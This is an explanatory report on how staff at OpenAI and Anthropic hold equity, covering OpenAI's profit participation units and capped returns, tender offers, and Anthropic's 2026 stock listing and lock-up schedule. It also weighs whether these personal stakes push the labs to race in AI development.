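# Employee Equity and Tender Offers as Personal Financial Stakes in the AI Race

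## Mission-driven AI labs and what their staff own

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are American mission-driven labs, meaning AI developers whose founding documents put a public purpose alongside or above profit. Both also pay their staff partly in equity, which made many employees rich as investors bid up the price of AI companies. An employee whose wealth depends on how the company fares against its rivals may have a private reason to want AI built faster than would best serve the mission. It is harder to say whether employees act on that reason, or whether a tax on company profits would weaken it.

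### How two public missions acquired shareholders

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In the founding announcement, which Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI's leaders set out to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But the strongest AI systems needed far more computing power than the founders had planned for, and in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary that could take investors' money and offer employees "startup-like equity".

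OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled this subsidiary, and a cap limited what anyone could earn from it. First-round investors could get back at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds. Everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where payouts and the mission might conflict.

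OpenAI once treated the size of private financial stakes as a safety matter, and its cap on returns was meant to do more than share the proceeds. *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the company limited returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work.)

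OpenAI removed its cap on returns in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the conversion in *Built to benefit everyone*. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Staff had previously held profit participation units, which are contractual claims on future profits. Everyone now holds ordinary stock, and according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, returns have no ceiling. The Foundation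 still appoints the company's directors, but its wealth now also rises with the share price.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 to start Anthropic, as Hetzner (2023) recounted in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* the company conceded that this legal form only permits directors to consider the public's interests and does not make them accountable to the public. To address this, it created a trust designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of share that lets them elect part of the board. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the share of the board they elect would grow in steps from one seat in five to a majority.

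It is unclear how much of a check this provides. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats in October 2026, four of which the Trust could fill. The Trust had left one of its seats empty, so its appointees made up only half of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives the seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and gives employees a limited vote of their own. A large enough majority of shareholders can also end the Trust. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that he expects trustees to back off when investors strongly object, because "they don't want to be thrown out".

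### Equity as pay

A young company with ambitious plans and little cash can pay people in equity. The grant requires no cash up front, appeals to people who believe in the company, and gives them a reason to stay. OpenAI gave roughly this account in 2019, when it listed computing power and "attracting and retaining talented people" among the things it would spend billions on. The practice has continued even where cash is no longer short. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so competition for staff presumably explains the equity better than a need to save cash does.

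An imaginary company has 100 million shares and a valuation of $1 billion, so each share is worth $10. The valuation is the price of the whole company, which for a private company is set by the latest funding round or share sale. A new engineer receives 10,000 restricted stock units (RSUs), each a promise to deliver one share once she meets stated conditions, usually time in the job. She also receives 10,000 stock options, each a right to buy one share at today's $10, whatever the price later. Both grants vest over four years, so she earns a quarter of each for every year she stays. If she leaves after two years, she keeps half.

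Four years later, investors value the company at $5 billion. It has issued 25 million new shares in the meantime, most of them to pay later hires, so each share is worth $40 instead of the $50 it would have been worth without them. This effect is called dilution. Equity pay reduces existing owners' stakes in the company even though no cash changes hands. The engineer's RSUs have become shares worth $400,000. Her options are worth $300,000, because she must still pay $10 for each share. If the share price had fallen to $8 instead, the RSUs would have been worth $80,000 and the options nothing, so the value of options depends more heavily on the company's success.

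While the company stays private, its shares have no open market, so the engineer has little liquidity (the ability to turn equity into cash) until someone organises a sale or the company lists on a stock exchange.

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). New investors paid $83 a share, which gave employees a gain of about $80 on each option, or some $144 billion in all, not counting another 1.1 billion awards of other kinds.

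### What counts as racing, and what counts as a personal stake

Racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or less cautiously, than a developer would without rivals. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that a newer statement of the company's principles omits that promise.

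The definition compares a lab with a hypothetical version of itself that nobody can observe. Quick releases alone are therefore weak evidence of racing, since a lab without rivals might also hurry, perhaps because its leaders think delay would lead to deaths. People can also race without wanting money. OpenAI argued in the same Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence on how AGI turns out. Anthropic argues that its safety research depends on building frontier models, the most capable of their day, which commercial success helps to pay for. Someone who accepts that reasoning will want to keep up with competitors even if they own no shares.

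A staff stake is the part of an employee's wealth that rises and falls with the employer's value. Salary is mostly excluded because it stays the same whether the valuation doubles or halves, so long as the company can pay it. Cash bonuses are also excluded once the company has paid them. CTech reported one-time bonuses of several million dollars each for some of OpenAI's researchers and engineers.

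Prestige is a separate motive. People like to have built the best model in the world, however they are paid. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had no equity in the company and a salary of about $76,000 when Fortune (2026) reported on its pay, so a direct shareholding did not drive him to expand it. Investors also add pressure because they want returns. Microsoft would want its 27% stake in OpenAI to grow in value even if every engineer there worked only for wages, and a company that needs outside capital has to take its investors' wishes into account.

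A thought experiment can separate these motives. Suppose a lab replaced all staff equity with cash of the same value, invested elsewhere, while its mission, investors and rivals stayed the same. Any resulting reduction in racing would be due to the staff stake. No lab has tried this, and most of the evidence doesn't separate the motives.

### The argument in five premises

The case that staff equity feeds the race, and that taxing company profits could cool it, runs as follows:

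1. Staff hold stakes that are large beside their wages.
2. Those stakes gain when their lab is ahead.
3. The stakes change what staff do.
4. What staff do changes the lab's pace.
5. Taxes on company profits shrink the stakes enough to matter.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, staff equity speeds up AI development. Premise 5 turns that into a claim about policy. If any premise is false, the argument that a tax would slow development through its effect on staff equity fails, though a tax might still slow a lab in another way, such as by leaving it less to spend on computing.

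The figures behind premise 1 are very large but hard to interpret. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, Fortune reported. *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, from NCEO, an American centre for employee ownership, puts that at 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies around the time they went public, before adjusting for inflation. For Anthropic, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put employees' combined holdings at $232 billion at the listing price, or roughly $44 million per employee. The two companies' figures are not comparable, because OpenAI's covers a single year's pay and Anthropic's covers holdings built up over years. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held more than $10 million, which suggests that a typical holding was much nearer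 $10 million than the $44 million mean, though still large. Premise 1 would fail if most staff, recent hires in particular, held little compared with a few years' salary, or if they had already sold most of their shares and put the money elsewhere.

The most direct support for premise 2 comes from Anthropic's own account of its business. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in getting AI to do AI research. He also links its slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'. But being ahead doesn't mean being hasty, and shareholders have reason to want caution if customers punish unreliable products or if one bad accident would wreck the share price. Valuations might also rise and fall together across the industry, largely regardless of who leads. Some of the analysts Cameron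 quotes took Anthropic's strong first day as good news for the whole technology sector, which fits that possibility better than a contest in which one lab's gain is another's loss.

Most of the argument's psychological assumptions are in premise 3. Hetzner described OpenAI's employees as facing a choice between profits and purpose after the board dismissed Altman and then took him back in November 2023. Many of them may have seen no such choice, because they believed that the purpose was to build AGI quickly. Premise 3 would be weaker if employees with large and small stakes behaved alike, or if people gave up vested equity to criticise their lab. One engineer among thousands also has hardly any effect on the valuation, so working faster to raise the value of their own shares brings them almost no return.

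That crisis is also the best-known support for premise 4. Gioino writes that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision. So staff acting together can determine who runs a lab, but how fast the lab works may depend far more on computing power, capital, a few executives and what competitors release. If those factors set the pace regardless of what employees want, premise 4 is false. It could also become less true over time, since a lab that automates AI research will presumably need its researchers less.

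Premise 5 assumes that a share's price depends on the profits buyers expect the company to keep after tax, so a higher tax on profits should lower the price. It is doubtful that the fall would be "enough to matter". According to Cameron's figures, Anthropic's shares sold at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17. An employee who has experienced swings of that size may not change course over a tax that lowers the price by a few per cent. Premise 5 would also weaken if investors expected little taxable profit for many years, or if the labs granted their staff more shares to make up the difference.

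## What a profit participation unit gave its holder

The profit participation units (PPUs) that OpenAI's staff held before October 2025 paid out only up to a ceiling. A low ceiling would have weakened the case that staff equity intensifies the AI race, because employees would have stopped gaining from OpenAI's success once their units reached it. Some accounts report a ceiling of ten times the grant's value, but there is little evidence for that figure, and OpenAI has published few of the terms.

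### A claim on profits

Employees received their units from a holding company rather than from their employer. In a letter to an employee who resigned in 2024, OpenAI (2024) named the issuer as Aestas Management Company, LLC, or, for some grants, the related Aestas, LLC (formerly OpenAI Holdings, LP). Units in the management company corresponded to units in Aestas, LLC, which depended on OpenAI's for-profit business for its money. The nonprofit controlled the arrangement through OpenAI GP, which acted as manager.

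OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) opens with a warning that the company "may never make a profit". The company could put all its cash flow back into research without owing its members anything. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI had also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if its investors then got nothing. PPU holders were therefore entitled to a share of whatever OpenAI chose to pay out, but could not force a payout.

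Employees who left OpenAI kept the economic rights of their vested units only if they signed a release of legal claims, a condition that led to the 2024 dispute. They could not vote on company matters or inspect the accounts. At most, they could pay an independent accounting firm once a year to check that they had received what OpenAI owed them.

The main differences from other kinds of equity are these:

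| | What the holder has | What the holder pays | Ceiling on gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share | Part-ownership of the company | The share price, if buying | None |
| Stock option | A right to buy a share at a fixed price | The fixed price | None |
| RSU | A promise of a share after a period of service | Nothing | None |
| PPU | A claim on part of future profits | Nothing | Yes, size uncertain |

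The business writer Raines argued in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* that a PPU was riskier than a share because it would be worthless if OpenAI never made a profit, unless the holder found a more hopeful buyer. Shares in an unprofitable company can still be valuable, and Raines gave the example of Uber, which went public without having turned a profit. This somewhat overstates the difference, because people bought Uber's shares largely in the expectation of eventual profits, and investors bought PPUs for the same reason. The ceiling matters more, since it applied even if OpenAI did very well.

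Raines also compared PPUs with profits interests, which some other private companies grant. These often carry a threshold, so holders share only in profits above a set amount. A threshold would have made the PPU resemble an option, which pays only for growth after the grant. But OpenAI's staff apparently sold their units at the full price, with no threshold deducted, so in practice a PPU behaved more like an RSU.

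It is less clear where employees stood in the order of payment. According to *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, the earliest investors and employees were to be paid first and Microsoft after them. Fortune reported in January 2023 that Microsoft's new investment of up to $10 billion could give it most of OpenAI's profits for years. Both could be true if the claims ahead of Microsoft's were small. OpenAI's own announcement establishes only that the nonprofit came last. If Sacra is right, OpenAI needed to make only moderate profits to pay early employees in full, so they had less to gain from enormous ones.

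### Grant value, vesting and the wait before selling

OpenAI valued new grants at the price investors had most recently paid employees for their units, according to the pay website levels.fyi, which Raines quotes. All units had the same price, regardless of when OpenAI issued them. A recruit offered "$2 million in PPUs" therefore received a number of units rather than a sum of money. Fortune (2024) reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank was buying units at $210 each that December. At that price, $2 million came to about 9,500 units.

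A grant of that size was not unusual. In late 2023, Asplund's *OpenAI governance by force* put the minimum pay of technical staff at $925,000 a year, about a third of it in cash. That leaves roughly $620,000 a year in equity, or $2.5 million over four years. Asplund estimated that an engineer with two years at the company could sell about $8 million of PPUs when investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

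Under the 2023 agreement, nothing vested until the grant's first anniversary, when a quarter did. The rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years, though OpenAI could agree other terms with anyone it chose. At the original price, a $2 million grant meant $500,000 after a year and then about $42,000 a month. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI cut the initial wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. The reported aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they had any equity.

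Employees could not freely sell even their vested units. Any transfer needed OpenAI's consent, and in practice staff sold through tender offers, which are organised sales at one set price. The reports all give a two-year wait before staff could take part, but they differ on when it began. For the December 2024 sale, Fortune's source described units that OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier. For the 2025 sale, Fortune (2025) reported that sellers must have spent two years at the company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* mentions only a two-year wait.

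The difference matters to long-serving staff who received later grants. An employee with five years' service and a one-year-old grant could have sold the vested quarter of that grant under the second condition but not under the first. The 2023 agreement contains neither condition and let the manager decide who could sell, how much, when and at what price, so the wait was probably a rule that OpenAI set for each sale and could have changed.

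### How firm is the tenfold cap?

OpenAI capped what employees could earn. In its 2019 announcement, it applied the cap to "investors and employees" and said it would negotiate the cap in advance with each partner. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, described employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft as entitled to different parts of OpenAI's future profits, which had all been capped until recently.

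The size of the employees' cap is uncertain. The 2019 announcement gives only the hundredfold cap for first-round investors, and the published part of the 2023 agreement gives no multiple. The anonymous note *OpenAI August 2025 Retention Bonus Structure* gives a tenfold cap for PPUs but attributes it only to unnamed reports. Sacra's profile puts the cap for the earliest employees at 100 times. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* traces the history of the investors' caps and cites Altman's 2021 description of the cap as "single digits now", but says it is unclear how employee equity worked.

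That post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increase applied to staff, a tenfold cap would have become about 25-fold after five years. The tenfold figure is best treated as unconfirmed, though it helps illustrate a cap's effect.

Suppose an employee receives PPUs worth $2 million with a tenfold cap, and a colleague receives $2 million of equity without one. Both grants vest in full, there is no dilution, and OpenAI eventually earns enough profit to justify its valuation. Their holdings are then worth:

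| Growth in the company's value | With a tenfold cap | Without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10 times | $20 million | $20 million |
| 30 times | $20 million | $60 million |

The cap makes no difference until the company has grown tenfold. Up to then, each holder gains $2 million every time the company's value rises by an amount equal to its original value. Beyond tenfold growth, the capped holder gains nothing more, and a tax on profits would cost that holder nothing as long as enough profit remained to reach the cap.

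### Did buyers take the cap into account?

The example assumes that the employee keeps the units until OpenAI pays out its profits. Most of the money staff received came from investors in tender offers, so the cap limited their proceeds only if it limited what investors would pay.

If the cap stayed with a unit after a sale, a careful buyer should have paid less for the unit even before it reached the cap, because the cap limits the payout in the best outcomes. Under the 2023 agreement, the economic terms of a holding passed to its buyer by default, though OpenAI could consent to other terms. If a company is equally likely to end up worth nothing or 20 times its value at the time of the grant, an uncapped claim is worth ten times the grant price on average, while a claim capped at ten times the grant price is worth only five times.

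Units from different years should also have sold at different prices. OpenAI's first outside investors bought in at a $1 billion valuation, according to Asplund. Asplund's return figures for 2021 investors imply a valuation of about $20 billion that year. In December 2024, when SoftBank was offering $210 a unit, the valuation was $157 billion.

Ignoring dilution, a unit from the time of the first investment would have had a grant price of about $1.30 and a tenfold cap of about $13, while one from 2021 would have had a grant price of about $27 and a cap of about $270. Nobody would knowingly pay $210 for a unit that could never return more than $13. Accounting for dilution raises the estimate of the older unit's cap, but OpenAI would have had to issue roughly 15 new units for every old one to bring that cap to $210.

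Fortune nevertheless reported a single price for every eligible seller, possibly because the cap did not pass to buyers on the old terms, the employees' cap was much higher than tenfold, or SoftBank expected the caps to disappear. SoftBank had some reason by then to expect this, since The Information reported that in autumn 2024 OpenAI had promised investors, including SoftBank, that it would change its structure.

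The Information reported that in a 2023 tender, before that commitment, investors bought employees' profit units at a price implying a valuation of about $27 billion. That was 27 times the valuation at which the first investors bought in, well beyond a tenfold cap, though moderate dilution could explain the gap in this case. More recently, according to Index.vn, the holdings of employees who had joined seven years earlier rose more than 100-fold. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold limit on what staff could get for their units, although OpenAI's plan to remove the caps may have contributed to the rise.

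Judging by these prices, the cap probably did little to reduce what staff earned by selling. It could still have limited what employees earned if they never sold, but few would keep units close to the cap if an investor was offering the full price.

### How the holder paid tax

Holders typically paid capital gains tax when they sold their PPUs, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI*, the most credible account of the tax treatment. It comes from Aspiriant, a financial adviser whose clients include OpenAI employees. In the United States, capital gains are usually taxed at a lower rate than wages if the holder has owned the asset for more than a year.

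VestedGrant's anonymous guide *The OpenAI PPU (Profit Participation Unit)* contradicts this. It describes the PPU as a form of deferred pay and says OpenAI treated the proceeds of its 2024 tenders as wages. It puts the difference in tax at 17 to 22 percentage points, which would be $3.4 million to $4.4 million on a $20 million sale.

Aspiriant's account is more likely to be right. VestedGrant names a different issuer from the one in OpenAI's exit letter, and the 2023 agreement has the features of a partnership, in which people own interests they can sell at a gain. The agreement gave each member a capital account and required holders to report themselves as members for income tax even if they had lost their other membership rights. But Aspiriant is a wealth adviser, and its leaflet doesn't have the authority of a tax ruling. OpenAI also made no promise about tax in the release it asked leavers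 to sign.

Aspiriant explains that the newer grants, RSUs, may bring an income tax bill at a sale or listing, and that employees often have to sell some of the shares at once to cover it. The move from PPUs to RSUs may therefore have left new recruits with less after tax from a grant of the same size. Unlike a cap, however, personal tax still leaves the employee with part of every extra dollar, for example 60 cents.

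### From units to ordinary stock

In May 2025, Altman told employees that OpenAI would replace its "complex capped-profit structure" with one "where everyone has stock". In the letter, which OpenAI (2025) published, he argued that the old structure had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not now that there were many strong AI companies. In effect, he was saying that OpenAI gave up its limits on private returns because it had rivals. The Information reported a more immediate reason, the commitment made to investors the previous autumn, and noted that removing the caps made a stock market listing possible again.

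According to Aspiriant, PPUs became common stock in the recapitalisation of October 28, 2025. OpenAI did not publish the conversion rate. The rate would matter a great deal if the caps had been real limits, because a generous one would have given early employees value that previously belonged to the nonprofit.

It is unclear exactly when OpenAI began granting RSUs. Fortune called the units in the December 2024 sale "restricted stock units", but it was probably using the term loosely for PPUs, since OpenAI had issued those units more than two years earlier. According to the anonymous note on retention bonuses, OpenAI was still offering PPUs as an alternative to cash in August 2025. Aspiriant associates RSUs with grants made after the recapitalisation, so they most likely came into general use in late 2025. CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* that in June 2026 OpenAI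 filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A public prospectus would presumably show when the RSUs began.

In principle, ending a cap changes how people feel about risk. Suppose OpenAI has already grown tenfold, so the employee's $2 million grant is now worth $20 million. The company could release a new model early, with equal chances that the model succeeds and takes OpenAI to 30 times its original value or that an accident cuts it to twice its original value.

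With a tenfold cap, the employee gets either $20 million or $4 million, an average of $12 million, and would do better if OpenAI waited. Without the cap, the outcomes are $60 million and $4 million, an average of $32 million, so the early release looks attractive. OpenAI gave this danger as its reason for limiting returns.

However, the cap could only have restrained people whose units were near it, and each new grant would have had its own cap based on the latest price. Ignoring dilution, an employee who joined when OpenAI was worth $157 billion would not have reached a tenfold cap until it was worth $1.57 trillion, and CBS News put its value at $852 billion in June 2026. For that employee, a PPU and a share offered nearly the same reward for growth. Many staff had recent grants because OpenAI was hiring quickly, growing from about 400 employees around the time of the 2023 tender to 770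 that November.

The new structure contains a weak substitute for the cap. The OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Those shares would dilute everyone else's holdings, including employees'. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, but the Foundation would presumably receive only part of the growth beyond tenfold, whereas under the old structure the nonprofit was to receive everything above the caps.

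The end of the caps should have mattered most to OpenAI's earliest employees, who were closest to their limits and may also have had more influence over decisions because of their seniority. But if investors were already paying full price for old units, these employees could avoid the cap by selling, and the recapitalisation mainly helped those who wanted to keep their stake.

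## How tender offers and a stock listing turn staff shares into money

OpenAI's staff still depend on tender offers to turn their equity into cash, while Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. The terms of a sale affect how much of an employee's wealth stays tied to the lab and when the lab's fortunes matter most to them.

### How a tender offer works

In the December 2024 sale to SoftBank, for example, OpenAI units sold for $210 each, a price that matched the company's valuation in a funding round that October (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*).

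A company can price a staff sale at the valuation from a recent funding round, but it doesn't have to. In August 2025 OpenAI was planning a staff sale at a $500 billion valuation while still raising money from investors at $300 billion, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025). SoftBank had recently bought another $1 billion of shares from employees at the $300 billion valuation, in a deal the two sides had begun negotiating earlier. Employees who sold in that deal got a price 40% lower than that of the planned sale.

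The buyer is usually an outside investor, but it can also be the company. A purchase by an outside investor doesn't affect the company's cash. When the company buys, it spends money it could have used for computing power, and everyone who keeps their shares then owns a slightly larger part of a company with less cash.

OpenAI decided who could sell shares to SoftBank. About 400 current and former employees met its two-year waiting requirement. The company had over 2,000 employees by then, so most of its staff could not sell any.

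It also limited each seller to $10 million. A current employee with 100,000 eligible units, worth $21 million, could sell only about 47,600 of them. SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of units, but $2 billion worth were eligible. If everyone had wanted to sell, OpenAI would have filled current employees' orders first, up to the limit, and former employees could have counted on selling only $2 million each.

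Eligible holders had until December 24 to decide whether to sell and how much. US securities rules at the time required a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. Anyone who missed the deadline had to wait for the next sale, which OpenAI was not obliged to hold.

So OpenAI controlled almost everything except whether an eligible person chose to sell. In the 2025 sale, Clark reports, it also did not let its investors sell alongside staff, which left more of the buyers' money for employees. Earlier tenders had restricted former staff, especially those who joined competitors, but OpenAI loosened those rules in 2024. Goldman pointed out that Anthropic's co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark seemed to qualify for the SoftBank sale if they still owned OpenAI units. Anthropic declined to comment. If they did own units, they had a financial interest in the success of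 Anthropic's main rival.

Companies run these sales largely to keep employees. Wilson (2026) explains in *AI liquidity* that employees can owe tax on equity before they can sell any of it. They may also grow frustrated with wealth they cannot use. OpenAI also had to compete with Meta, which was hiring OpenAI's researchers on very large salaries in 2025. But employees who can sell everything have less reason to stay, so limiting each person's sales also helps the company.

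### OpenAI's sales so far

By June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which paid its employees more than $9 billion, according to reporting by The Information that Wilson cites. These are the best-known sales, including one that followed in August:

| Sale | Valuation | Buyer | Amount | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed after the November 2023 crisis | $86 billion | Outside investors | Unclear | Unclear |
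| December 2024 | $157 billion | SoftBank | Up to $1.6 billion | About 400 eligible, limit of $10 million each |
| Mid-2025 | $300 billion | SoftBank | $1 billion | Unclear |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Outside investors | $6.6 billion | More than 600, limit of $30 million each |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | OpenAI | About $7 billion | Unclear |

OpenAI's October 2025 share sale almost certainly valued the company at $500 billion, though some accounts say $400 billion. Clark gave the $500 billion figure when OpenAI was planning the sale, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* gives it for the completed sale. The company's restructuring later that month implied the same value.

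In June, Wilson reported that OpenAI was planning a tender at its March valuation of $730 billion, which excluded the new money investors were putting in. The August 2026 figure of $852 billion presumably includes that money. Both valuations would then imply the same share price, because the investment increased the company's value and its number of shares by the same proportion.

The three middle sales in the table add up to as much as $9.2 billion, so OpenAI's earlier sales were probably small by comparison. Carta, which keeps share records for private companies, counted $1.7 billion in total staff sales in 2025. The October 2025 sale was nearly four times that, so Carta's figure evidently leaves out OpenAI.

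About 75 people reportedly sold the maximum of $30 million each in October 2025. Together they would have received $2.25 billion, about a third of the total paid, and the other sellers would have averaged roughly $8 million each. Those who reached the limit may well have wanted to sell more.

Since December 2024, the limit on each employee's sales had risen from $10 million to $30 million, and OpenAI's valuation had also tripled. Ignoring dilution, an employee cashing out $30 million at the new price would sell about 45,000 of the old units, slightly fewer than the $10 million limit had allowed. OpenAI's largest holders could therefore take out far more cash without selling more of their holdings.

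### Why Anthropic's staff kept their shares

Anthropic held its first buyback in May 2025, after investors valued it at $58 billion, and arranged a larger sale in early 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), the $350 billion valuation used for the second sale excluded the money from a funding round then under way. That round raised $30 billion and took the valuation to $380 billion.

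Outlook Business reports that outside investors had lined up between $5 billion and $6 billion for the shares. Current and former staff could take part after one year at the company, half the time OpenAI required. But the sale reportedly fell short of $6 billion because staff chose to keep their shares.

The Information estimated in June 2026 that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares in five years. OpenAI's employees accounted for more than $9 billion of that, which leaves less than $5 billion for Anthropic's two sales combined.

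Employees who kept their shares soon saw them rise in value. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Subtracting the $65 billion they had just invested leaves $900 billion, about 2.4 times the February valuation of $380 billion. Assuming the company issued no other new shares, an employee who sold $1 million of stock in the tender missed a further gain of about $1.4 million within a few months.

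The weak response to the tender suggests that many of Anthropic's employees chose to keep a large stake. Their motives are less clear. They may have believed in the company's mission or planned to give the shares to charity, but anyone who simply expected a stock market listing at a higher price would also have kept their shares.

### Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and trading began the next day. It raised about $119.5 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, provided $26 billion of that by buying non-voting shares in a separate sale at the same price.

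A tender has one price for everyone, but a listed share has a new price every moment. The value of an employee's holding therefore changed a great deal in the first two weeks:

| Date | Share price | Value of 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $8.3 million |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | $11.2 million |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $9.7 million |
| November 20, close | $88.30 | $8.8 million |
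| November 25, close | $82.79 | $8.3 million |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $10.6 million |
| December 2, close | $111.78 | $11.2 million |

The November 30 price comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and most of the others come from Lee. The shares also touched $73.85 during the week of November 25. Lee attributes the swings partly to the small number of shares on the market, less than 9% of the company, which let fairly small orders move the price. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that US share indexes hit seven-month lows on the first day, so general market conditions don't explain the strong start.

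### Who could sell, and when

After a listing, insiders usually can't sell their shares during a lock-up period, which often lasts about six months and protects new investors from a sudden flood of shares. Anthropic had considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Anthropic settled on a staged schedule that let some insiders sell immediately but runs until November 2027.

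Anthropic's non-founder directors and officers, and its current and former employees and consultants, could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An earlier version of the filing capped these sales at 10% of the group's holdings under the lock-up, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

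At the offer price, 315 million shares were worth about $26 billion, more than the roughly $21 billion that known private sales at the two labs had raised by then. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those 315 million shares the holders sold. Traders exchanged 857 million shares on the first day, but that figure doesn't separate employees from other sellers.

The next releases are as follows:

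| Date | Shares that become free to sell |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| May 17, 2027, or two days after first-quarter results if earlier | 3 billion |

Lee found one source that gave February 26 for the fourth release, but the filing put it 76 days after the prospectus, on February 2.

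These figures cover outside investors as well as staff. For example, 129 million of the shares due for release on December 15 are non-voting. The schedule therefore shows when employees may be able to sell, but not how much of each release belongs to them.

By February the number of shares available to trade could more than double, from 1.13 billion to about 2.75 billion. MarketWatch warns that so much new supply could push the price down. An employee who expects this has a reason to sell early, even if they are optimistic about the company.

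The seven co-founders have already taken out nearly $2 billion between them, according to *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires* (Faisal, 2026). Cameron puts each founder's fortune at over $20 billion, so this is little more than 1% of their holdings and has barely changed their personal stakes in the company's success.

OpenAI has no comparable timetable. It filed confidentially to list in June 2026 but had not done so by early December, so its staff still rely on tenders. Ken Smythe, who runs a firm that trades private shares, told The Information that tenders are "just a release valve" and don't remove the reasons to list. Both labs also wanted a listing to help pay for computing.

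### What the $232 billion figure includes

The widely reported estimate that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity, or about $44 million each, comes from a simple calculation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) adds employees' 1.77 billion options to their 1.03 billion RSUs, multiplies the total by $83 to get $232.5 billion, and divides that by the number of employees to get $43.9 million.

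Even without a lock-up, staff could not have turned all of this into cash. The RSUs, worth about $85 billion, had not vested by the day of the listing, so their holders had to stay at the company to earn them. Employees would also have to pay about $5 billion to exercise their options. Subtracting the RSUs and the exercise cost leaves about $142 billion, or $27 million per employee before tax. Some of the options may not have vested either.

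On the other hand, the estimate leaves out shares that employees already owned outright. If 315 million shares were 10% of the insider group's holdings, the group held about 3.15 billion shares and awards, roughly 350 million more than the options and RSUs combined. Some of those extra shares presumably belong to current staff, although the group also includes former employees, consultants and directors.

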